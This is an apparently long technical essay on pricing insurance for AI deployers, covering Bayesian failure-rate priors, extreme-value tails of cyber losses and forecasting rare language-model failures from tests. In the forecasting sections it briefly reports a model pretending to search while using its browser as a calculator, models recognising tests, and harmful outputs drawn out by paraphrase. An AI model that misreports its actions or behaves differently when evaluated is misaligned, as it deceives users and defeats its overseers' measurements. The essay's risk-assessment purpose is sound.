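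| Accident-free reactor-years | Belief in 1 in 400 | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 780 |
| 400 | 27% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 4,100 |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 14,700 |

The mean stays close to the pessimistic rate for so long because that rate is 50 times the other. Even at a probability of 27%, the pessimistic rate accounts for 95% of the expected accidents. A single accident would raise the mean much faster than accident-free years lower it. If one had occurred during the first 400 reactor-years, the probability of the pessimistic rate would have risen to 95% and the mean to 1 in 420.

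A deployer whose insurer assumes a high failure rate can therefore expect its premium to fall slowly, unless it runs so many tasks that the assumed rate would have produced several failures.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may be able to defend one or two beliefs about a failure rate but not a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and other reliability researchers developed, starts from those few beliefs. The assessor updates every prior consistent with them on the evidence and reports the most pessimistic result.

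Take the wide gamma prior that gave an estimate of 0.40 incidents per million tasks after a million clean ones. It gave the deployer roughly an even chance of a rate below 1. Suppose this is the only part of the curve that the insurer can justify. To find the worst case, place half the probability at exactly 1, the highest rate the belief allows for that half. The other half must go above 1. A very high rate would be hard to reconcile with a clean record, and a rate just above 1 would barely raise the average. The most damaging position turns out to be 2.28. After a million clean tasks, the estimate is

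(1 × e^(−1) + 2.28 × e^(−2.28)) / (e^(−1) + e^(−2.28)) = 1.28

This is more than three times the original 0.40. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the gamma curve, which put a good deal of probability on rates very close to zero.

More clean tasks barely lower the conservative estimate. After ten million, it is still 1.03, compared with 0.05 under the gamma prior, and it can never fall below 1. The insurer has claimed nothing about how the probability below 1 is distributed, so the method uses the worst-case distribution. A second justified belief would lower the estimate more. If the insurer can also defend a 10% chance that the rate is below 0.1, the estimate after a million clean tasks falls from 1.28 to 0.96.

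An insurer that priced everything this way would lose customers to less cautious rivals. The method is more useful as a check, because a large gap between the conservative estimate and the usual one means the price depends on a part of the prior that nobody has justified.

### Whether the prior decides the answer

Critics of Bayesian methods object that analysts can choose a prior that gives the conclusion they want. This is a fair complaint when data are sparse. The earlier estimates of 0.40 and 1.43 for the same clean record differed only in their priors, and a deployer negotiating a premium would prefer the lower one.

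The usual reply is that an explicit prior at least lets others see the assumption. An underwriter who picks a premium by feel also has a prior, but nobody can examine it. Murray and colleagues defend their numbers this way, arguing that published estimates let experts find exactly where they disagree.

The nuclear case partly supports them. The Reactor Safety Study set out its reasoning, so the Union of Concerned Scientists could revise the study's figures and arrive at risks about 60 times higher, whereas outsiders could only infer the insurers' beliefs from their prices. According to WISE, the NRC said after an official review that it did not regard the study's overall estimate of accident risk as reliable, but the study was still used in a nuclear engineering textbook at MIT.

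## Extreme-value theory and the largest losses

An insurer can use credibility weights and priors to estimate a failure rate. To turn that rate into an expected loss, the insurer also needs the average size of a loss, but a few enormous losses can make that average unreliable.

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, analysed a commercial database of cyber events. Its 113 losses from the unauthorised collection of personal data had a mean of $54.7 million but a median of only $450,000. The standard deviation and skewness imply that a single loss of about $5 billion made up roughly 80% of the total. An insurer whose records lacked that loss would have calculated an average of about $10.5 million. A second loss of the same size would nearly double the $54.7 million average.

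Extreme-value theory sets the average aside and models only the largest losses.

### Two limit theorems

The central limit theorem says that averages of many independent draws tend towards a normal distribution, provided the variance is finite. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the equivalent for maxima. Take the largest of n independent losses from one distribution, and rescale it as n grows so that it stays in a fixed range. If the rescaled maximum settles into a distribution at all, that distribution has the form

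P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) says how slowly the tail thins out, and its sign separates three types:

- **ξ above 0 (Fréchet):** the tail follows a power law, so very large losses remain possible.
- **ξ equal to 0 (Gumbel):** the tail thins roughly exponentially.
- **ξ below 0 (Weibull):** losses have a fixed upper limit.

Yearly maxima waste data, because ten years of records supply only ten of them. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem allows an analyst to use every loss above a high threshold u. For the same broad class of distributions, the amount by which a loss X exceeds u tends, as u rises, to a generalised Pareto distribution:

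P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β is a scale in dollars and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. Far out in a power-law tail, doubling a loss threshold multiplies the probability of exceeding it by 2^(−1/ξ), which is a quarter when ξ is 0.5 and a half when ξ is 1.

### The threshold method

The first step is to choose the threshold u, which is the main difficulty according to *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025). A low threshold lets in ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, while a high one leaves too few losses to fit. *Testing the Pareto law through a Stein-Laplace characterization* (2026) illustrates this with 2,167 Danish fire claims. Two tests rejected a pure power law for claims above 1 million kroner, but neither rejected it for thresholds of 1.5 million or higher.

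A test also rejects less often when it has less data. Malavasi and colleagues used the lowest threshold at which a test did not reject the generalised Pareto distribution. For computer processing errors, this rule kept all 39 losses, so the "tail" included a loss of about $300. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, mention the rougher rule of using the top 1% to 5% of losses.

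Next, the analyst fits ξ and β, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed losses most probable. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied 60,985 losses from cybercrime complaints to the French gendarmerie. They set the threshold at about €10,000, which left 2,994 losses above it. Maximum likelihood gave a shape parameter ξ of 0.98, but their own algorithm, which fits small and large losses together, gave 0.81.

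The third step is to check the fit. On logarithmic scales, the share of losses above each size should approach a straight line with slope −1/ξ. Analysts also plot the average excess over each threshold, which should rise in a straight line as the threshold increases. Chen and Wang warn that this second check fails when ξ is 1 or more.

On the French data, the algorithm's fit implied that one loss in 200 would exceed 13 times the average, but the actual figure was 25 times. Part of the gap may come from an inconsistency in the study. Its model puts 3.4% of losses above the threshold, although the 2,994 losses above it are 4.9% of the total. Using 4.9% would raise the estimate from 13 times the average to about 18.

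Finally, the analyst extrapolates with

P(X > x) = p × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

where p is the share of all losses above u. Suppose an insurer of AI deployers has 1,000 losses on file, of which 50 exceed $1 million, and fits a scale of $1 million and a shape of 0.7. The chance that a loss exceeds $20 million is

0.05 × (1 + 0.7 × 19)^(−1/0.7) = 0.0011, or about 1 in 890

even if the insurer has never paid a claim that large.

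### Infinite means and sampling error

Integrating the generalised Pareto formula over all y gives the mean excess, which is the average amount by which losses above the threshold exceed it:

e(u) = β / (1 − ξ), for ξ below 1

The mean excess is 2β when the shape ξ is 0.5, 4β at 0.75, 8β at 0.875 and 100β at 0.99. It doubles each time the gap between ξ and 1 halves, and becomes infinite at 1. The two French estimates have almost identical scales but imply mean excesses of about €42,000 and €476,000.

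When losses have an infinite mean, each loss is still finite, but the average of past losses never settles down because occasionally a new loss is large enough to pull it up again. An infinite mean also undermines the usual benefit of pooling risks, because when ξ is above 1, the typical total of n independent losses grows in proportion to n^ξ. With ξ = 1.35, an insurer with 100 times as many losses should expect a typical total about 500 times as large.

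The estimate of ξ is itself uncertain. With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately

(1 + ξ) / √k

For the insurer with 50 large losses and an estimated shape of 0.7, the standard error is 1.7/√50, or 0.24. The 95% interval is 0.7 ± 1.96 × 0.24, or 0.23 to 1.17, which includes shapes of 1 or more, where the mean is infinite. The mean excess would be $1.3 million at the lower end of the interval and $3.3 million at the estimate. With the scale held fixed, the chance that a loss exceeds $20 million rises from 1 in 30,000 at the lower end to 1 in 290 at the upper end.

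The insurer would need 124 losses above the threshold to rule out an infinite mean at that estimate. If those were the top 5% of losses, it would need about 2,500 in all.

The Hill estimator, which divides each large loss by the threshold and averages the logarithms of the results, has a smaller standard error of ξ/√k. The same 50 losses would give an interval of 0.51 to 0.89. The extra precision comes from assuming that the power law holds exactly from the threshold upwards.

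### Tails of cyber and operational losses

Cyberattacks and banks' operational failures, such as fraud and processing errors, are the risks most similar to AI failures that have enough recorded losses to fit an extreme-value model. The most recent study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to search insurance claims and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. Chen and Wang summarise the older results, including those of Moscadelli (2004) for banks and Eling and Wirfs (2019) for cyber losses. Many of these studies report a tail index, which is 1/ξ, so the table converts their figures to ξ.

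| Data | Sample | Shape ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber events with several victims, 2020–2024 (Henderson and colleagues) | Over 150 events | 1.35, for victims rather than money |
| French cybercrime complaints, 2015–2019 (Dacorogna and colleagues) | 2,994 losses above about €10,000 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Commercial cyber database, 2008–2020 (Malavasi and colleagues) | 3,792 losses | Above 2 in most categories |
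| Cyber incidents in an operational-risk database (Eling and Wirfs) | 1,579 incidents | About 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Banks' operational losses (Moscadelli) | Eight business lines | About 0.8 to 1.4 |

Most of the estimates are close to 1 or above it, but some of the highest are less reliable. Malavasi and colleagues had usable loss figures for only 3,792 of 132,126 events. If companies are more likely to reveal the cost of a huge loss than of a modest one, the sample will have a thicker tail than losses as a whole. Moscadelli's estimates implied an infinite mean in six of the eight business lines, but the result was statistically significant in only two.

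Dacorogna and colleagues conclude that the French losses have a finite mean and are therefore insurable. This conclusion depends on their preferred algorithm, because the 95% range for their maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail parameter is 0.93 to 1.04, which includes values that imply an infinite mean.

Henderson and colleagues counted victims because policy limits and deductibles hide the full financial loss. The tail shape they fitted to victim counts applies to financial losses only if the average loss per victim stays about the same as events grow. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit attack, which spread through file-transfer software, would occur once in 206 years. This is an average over 10,000 refits to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

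Averaging return periods makes such an event look rarer than it should. Suppose half the refits imply one event every 20 years and the other half imply one every 400. The average return period is 210 years, but the average annual probability is 2.6%, equivalent to once in 38 years. Two distributions with thinner tails fitted the data slightly better than the power law, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

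### The missing fit for AI losses

Nobody appears to have published a tail distribution fitted to financial losses from AI failures. The MIT tracker rates the severity of incidents from 0 to 5, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings as ranks. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the ratings would not estimate losses in dollars.

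*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) simulates dollar figures from assumed ranges, such as fines of $4,000 to $14,000. Its example reports only the results between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which excludes the largest losses, which a tail estimate is meant to measure. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* compares its severity scale with documented cyber and software losses but does not estimate a tail for AI agents.

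An insurer could use the tail shape of cyber losses as a prior for AI losses, but it should disclose this. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends tail figures only where a defensible loss distribution exists, and stress scenarios elsewhere. AI losses currently have no such distribution, so stress scenarios are the recommended option for them.

### Whether the tail is getting thicker

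Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst AI losses are growing even as incidents per unit of usage fall. Their earliest example is a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot. By 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They expect that wrongful-death suits over AI systems could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite Anthropic's Mythos models, which found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser, and experiments in which AI capabilities improved faster than reliability.

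This is evidence that AI can now do more expensive harm, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the loss distribution. The lawsuits contain allegations, the settlement values are forecasts, and finding a security flaw isn't a loss. Trout and colleagues don't fit a tail distribution. They conclude only that losses could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling them.

Record losses would also rise if the shape parameter ξ stayed constant, because the typical largest of n losses grows roughly in proportion to n^ξ. Trout and colleagues' incident index about quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Four times as many losses would make the largest about 2.6 times as big if ξ is 0.7, and about 6.5 times as big if ξ is 1.35. If AI losses resemble cyber losses, their tail may have been thick from the start, and the early years may have looked mild because there were few incidents.

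A rise in the number of incidents can't explain the whole increase from an airline refund to a loss of tens of millions of dollars. But the refund became famous because it was odd, and it was probably not the costliest AI failure of its year. Part of the increase may also come from larger tasks. If firms give agents tasks worth ten times as much, the scale parameter β may rise tenfold while the shape parameter ξ stays the same. An insurer can respond to a higher β by raising premiums and limits in proportion, but a higher ξ makes the largest losses grow much faster than the rest.

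The scale and shape parameters can move in opposite directions. In Malavasi and colleagues' fits for unauthorised contact or disclosure of personal data, the scale fell over time while the tail thickened. For malicious data breaches, the scale rose and the tail thinned.

An analyst would need many losses to separate these effects for AI. If the shape parameter rose from 0.7 to 0.9, about 620 losses above the threshold in each period would give only an even chance of detecting the change. The closest thing to a statistical test so far is in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which found a weak upward trend in driverless-car incidents weighted by severity (p = 0.078). Of those incidents, 96% were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", so the trend gives almost no information about extremes. Trout and colleagues may be right that severity is rising,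 but nobody has shown that the tail is thickening.

### Limits and ceilings

A policy limit makes the insurer's expected payment finite whatever the shape. Suppose the policy pays the part of each loss above u, up to a cap c. The average payment per loss above the threshold is

β/(1 − ξ) × [1 − (1 + ξc/β)^(1 − 1/ξ)]

or β × ln(1 + c/β) when ξ is exactly 1. The table uses a scale of $1 million.

| Cap on each payment | Average payment, ξ = 0.7 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 1.35 |
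|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.0 million | $2.4 million | $2.9 million |
| $100 million | $2.8 million | $4.6 million | $7.4 million |
| $1 billion | $3.1 million | $6.9 million | $15.7 million |
| None | $3.3 million | Infinite | Infinite |

With a $10 million cap, the highest average payment is only 45% above the lowest, while with a $1 billion cap it is five times the lowest. An insurer can therefore set a reasonable price at the lower cap without knowing the shape well, so an infinite-mean estimate doesn't make a risk uninsurable. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) reports shapes of 0.8 to 1.1 for marine liability claims, and reinsurers typically take on that tail for a negotiated premium.

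A policy limit caps the insurer's payment without reducing the loss. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, points out that the insured bears whatever lies above the limit. Limits also distort claims files. If a policy has a $10 million limit and the insurer records every loss that reached it as $10 million, an analyst who takes those entries at face value will underestimate the tail.

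Physical and financial limits cap the size of a loss. Albrecher and Beirlant show that German flood losses follow a power law until roughly the 15 worst years, then level off towards an estimated maximum of 0.28% of the value of all buildings. More often, the limit is so far above any recorded loss that it has no visible effect on the data. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) therefore notes that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean distribution.

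Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, show how to include a known ceiling on losses. They transform the losses so that the ceiling moves to infinity, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, and convert the result back. With a shape of 1 and a scale of $1 million, their formula gives a mean excess of about $6.3 million for a ceiling of $1 billion and $8.6 million for a ceiling of $10 billion. The mean excess is finite, but it depends on the ceiling, which the analyst has to justify.

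Taleb and Cirillo would set the ceiling on a deployer's own losses at the value of the company. Harm to other people can exceed that value, and the victims then bear the excess. A reinsurer's total losses can also exceed the cap in a single contract, because it may hold many contracts exposed to the same cause. A reinsurer that covers 1,000 deployers of one AI model for $10 million each could lose up to $10 billion.

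## Forecasting rare failures from test results

Nobody has enough recorded AI losses to fit the tail of a loss distribution, but a tester can run a model on as many queries as the budget allows and apply extreme-value statistics to the results.

In an ordinary test, the tester runs each query once and records a pass or a fail, and 1,000 passes support only an upper limit of 1 in 333 on the failure rate. A pass/fail record leaves out much of the useful information, because some queries may have come far closer to failure than others. The tester can measure how close each one came and use this to estimate the risk from worse queries that the test didn't include.

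### Three measures of risk

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed query draws a specified bad output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to define three measures of the risk from n queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
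- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers each query once.

With elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output. The worst-query risk is 0.001% and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Aggregate risk matters most to an insurer, because a bad output can lead to a claim no matter which query caused it.

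### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues first measure the elicitation probability p of each test query. When p is around one in a million, estimating it by sampling would take millions of answers per query. In most of their experiments, they instead chose one bad answer in advance and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer.

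They then turn each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, while p can't exceed 1. Next, they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score above ψ:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The line is justified if the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, which thins roughly exponentially. Finally, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n should exceed:

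ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast of worst-query risk for n queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. The tenth highest is roughly the highest probability we would expect among 100 queries. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points alone.

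| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.41 to the score, which divides −ln p by 1.5. Without the transformation, the forecast probability would grow a hundredfold with each tenfold increase, reach 100% at 100,000 queries and then exceed it.

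The same line gives the other two measures. About one query in 51,000 should have an elicitation probability above 1%. The average failure rate over all queries is about 1.3 per million, so the aggregate risk is 12% for 100,000 queries and 74% for a million.

This rate is about 2,000 times lower than the limit of 1 in 333 from the pass-or-fail test. The lower figure depends on the line staying straight, because about 92% of the expected failures come from the worst 1 in 1,000 queries, and a test of 1,000 queries would contain about one of those.

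### How accurate the forecasts have been

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models would give harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. They had up to 100,000 computer-generated queries for each substance, so they could make a forecast from a small sample and check it against a large one.

For worst-query risk, forecasts from a line fitted to the ten highest scores had an average log error of 1.7, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal fit to all the scores had an average log error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. For aggregate risk, the line's log error was 1.3, or a factor of 20.

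Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% of forecasts overall. If the 72% figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny, but a tiny probability can still matter a great deal over a billion queries.

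The forecasts did better in a test closer to a deployer's situation. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer uses to adapt a model to its business, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average log error was 0.06, or about 15%. These are early results on models that have since been replaced, and a multiple-choice answer may not predict what an agent does.

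*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a newer, less favourable test of the method. The test used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The forecasts might have been better with more data, since they used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used.

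Schwarzer and Niekum show that if the tail is straight, the usual way of placing the ten points makes the forecast too high on average. The worst underestimates can occur when the test set lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose that in the invented case, one query in 20,000 is of a kind that fails 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them, and the line would then look the same as before. But 100,000 real queries would contain about five. The worst-query risk would be at least 10% instead of 1.7%, and the failure rate would be 6.3 per million instead of 1.3.

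No method of fitting the line can correct for queries that aren't reflected in the test results. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the model to make its tail easier to forecast, and this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. They acknowledge that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

### Measuring very small probabilities

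The probability of one fixed bad answer leaves out every other wording of the same information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead measured the probability of any harmful answer. They gave 313 harmful test queries to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer, but 74% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each query. For the other four models, the share after 10,000 samples ranged from 18% to 99.5%.

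Drawing ten thousand samples per query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful output more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x) and the altered model gives it with probability q(x), each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

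Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model once in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, with an average weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is

50 × 1/1,000 / 500 = 1 in 10,000

Five hundred samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful answers. In the experiments, importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Importance sampling becomes unreliable if the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives more often, because a few answers then get very large weights.

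Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 500 new queries will. In one experiment, researchers used a random 30% of 7,725 queries (25 rewordings of each of 309) to forecast the results for the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate.

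This was a fairly easy test because, with a random split, nearly every query in the second group had a reworded version in the first. The formula also uses the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so it gives zero chance of anything worse than the worst test query. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding these measured probabilities into the line fit of Jones and colleagues, which would address that limitation.

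Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internals, which most deployers and insurers don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It generates random prompts, keeps the fraction that produce the worst answers, creates variations whose answers are at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, which cost a deployer money. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

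The best estimator also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on small models for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for failure-causing inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another method tended to overestimate, and it performed best when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. An insurer might prefer that method for catastrophic failures, but overestimating the rate of ordinary failures loses customers.

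### How closely a test resembles real use

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the answers they get, but attackers do adapt. If the worst query has the forecast 1.7% chance of producing the bad output, someone who repeats it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting that output at least once. Rewording can matter even more than repetition. Angell and colleagues report a case where an innocent-looking paraphrase raised the probability of a bad output from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

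Accidents depend less on adaptation, because the customers of a bank's chatbot aren't usually trying to make it fail. But the test still has to include what customers ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release.

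Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the live product. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

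The method also reduces the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. If the model behaves better as a result, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more queries of the same kind won't correct it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

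Few outsiders have access to a provider's conversations. When a public collection of older chats was used instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which may still be good enough for an insurer. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the agent's tools, and gave it access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls. A GPT-5.4-based checker could tell real from simulated coding work only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

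Williams and colleagues also note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers usually have another language model judge whether each answer is bad. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who built such a system at Pinterest, give a formula for the effect of its mistakes. If θ is the true rate of bad items, r the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of good items that it wrongly flags, then

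measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

For a rare failure, the second term dominates. The table assumes a judge that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones.

| True failure rate | Correct flags per million answers | False flags per million answers | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 1 in a million | 0.9 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

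At a true rate of one in a million, the measured rate is about 1,000 times too high. In principle, the tester can solve the formula for θ:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

But the tester would have to know f to within about one in a million, which would take around a billion good answers checked by people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If r − f is only 0.1, dividing by it multiplies any error in the measured rate by ten.

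Having people check every flag takes much less work, since there are only about 1,000 per million answers in this example. That removes the false flags but doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a company's transaction agents and flagged nothing on one dataset. Zero flags put an upper limit on the failure rate only if people have measured the share of failures that the judge catches, because the rule of three needs that share to allow for missed failures.

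Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including by mistake. Such mistakes may be rare for the queries that Angell and colleagues used, since most of the answers are refusals, which are easy to recognise. They would probably be more common for a tax adviser, whose wrong answers can look much like right ones.

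Judges that give scores can also distort the estimated shape of a tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted generalised Pareto distributions to toxicity scores between 0 and 1 for four models. The estimated shape parameters were between 0.9 and 1.2, close to or above the point where the mean becomes infinite. The cap on scores at 1 caused these high values, and after a transformation removed it, the shape was close to zero or slightly negative. The estimated shapes for two versions of one model also differed by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000.

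### From a failure rate to a prior

An insurer must still convert even an accurate rate of bad outputs into a rate of claims:

claim rate = bad-output rate × share acted on × share of those that cause harm × share of those that lead to a paid claim

Suppose tests imply 40 bad outputs per million tasks. If users act on a quarter of them and a fifth of those actions cause harm, there are

40 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 2 incidents per million tasks

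If half of these incidents exceed the deductible and lead to a paid claim, the insurer pays one claim per million tasks. The shares depend more on the deployer than on the model. An agent that carries out its own decisions acts on every bad output, which would raise the incident rate from 2 to 8 per million tasks. None of these studies measured the shares, but a deployer could estimate the share of bad outputs that are acted on by counting in its logs how often staff accept or reject the system's suggestions.

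The result can serve as the mean of a prior in a credibility estimate. The prior also needs a spread, which can come from the record of past forecasts. Suppose that test-based rates are typically wrong by a factor of three, in line with the results of Williams and colleagues, and that the share acted on and the share causing harm are each wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the combined error is typically a factor of about 4.4. A gamma prior with a mean of 2 and that spread on the log scale has a shape of about 0.83 and carries as much weight as 0.42 million tasks. After a million tasks without an incident, the deployer's own record gets a weight of

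Z = 1 / (1 + 0.42) = 0.71

and the estimate falls from 2 to 0.59 incidents per million tasks.

The deployer can rerun the tests and set a new mean whenever the provider updates the model. But a small deployer's price would depend almost entirely on the test, because with 10,000 tasks its own record gets a weight of only 0.02. If the test understated the rate of bad outputs by a factor of 21, as happened with the browser calculator, the true rate would be 42 incidents per million tasks. The deployer would have a 66% chance of completing all 10,000 tasks without an incident, so its record would probably not reveal the error.

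## Catastrophe models and failures that strike many deployers at once

Even a good estimate for each deployer doesn't tell an insurer how bad a year its whole portfolio could have. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $10 million whatever the causes. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

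√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million = $3.1 million

If a single cause is behind all of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation is then

1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million = $99.5 million

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the risk that one cause will produce losses on many policies. A small amount makes a large difference. In the middle column of this table, nine-tenths of each deployer's risk is specific to that deployer, and the other tenth comes from a shared cause that hits all of them together once in 1,000 years.

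| | All independent | One-tenth shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $31 million | $99.5 million |
| Loss that one year in 200 exceeds or equals | $19 million | $18 million | $1 billion |

The 1-in-200-year loss is no higher in the middle column than in the first, because the shared cause is too rare to affect it. With 100,000 independent deployers, the standard deviation would fall to 3% of the expected total, but if one-tenth of the risk were shared, it would stay at about three times the expected total however many policies the insurer sold.

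### The parts of a catastrophe model

Insurers faced this problem with natural disasters long before AI. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2026) says a catastrophe model quantifies the risk from events such as storms, floods and wildfires. A typical model has four parts. The event set lists possible events, each with a yearly rate. The exposure map records what the insurer covers and where. The damage function converts the strength of an event at each location into a loss, and the policy terms convert that loss into a payment.

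A hurricane model takes one simulated storm, works out the wind speed at each insured building, estimates the damage, applies each policy's deductible and limit, and adds up the payments. It repeats this for thousands of other storms. Cyber models replace the storms with attacks and outages, and the map of buildings with a map of the technology each firm depends on.

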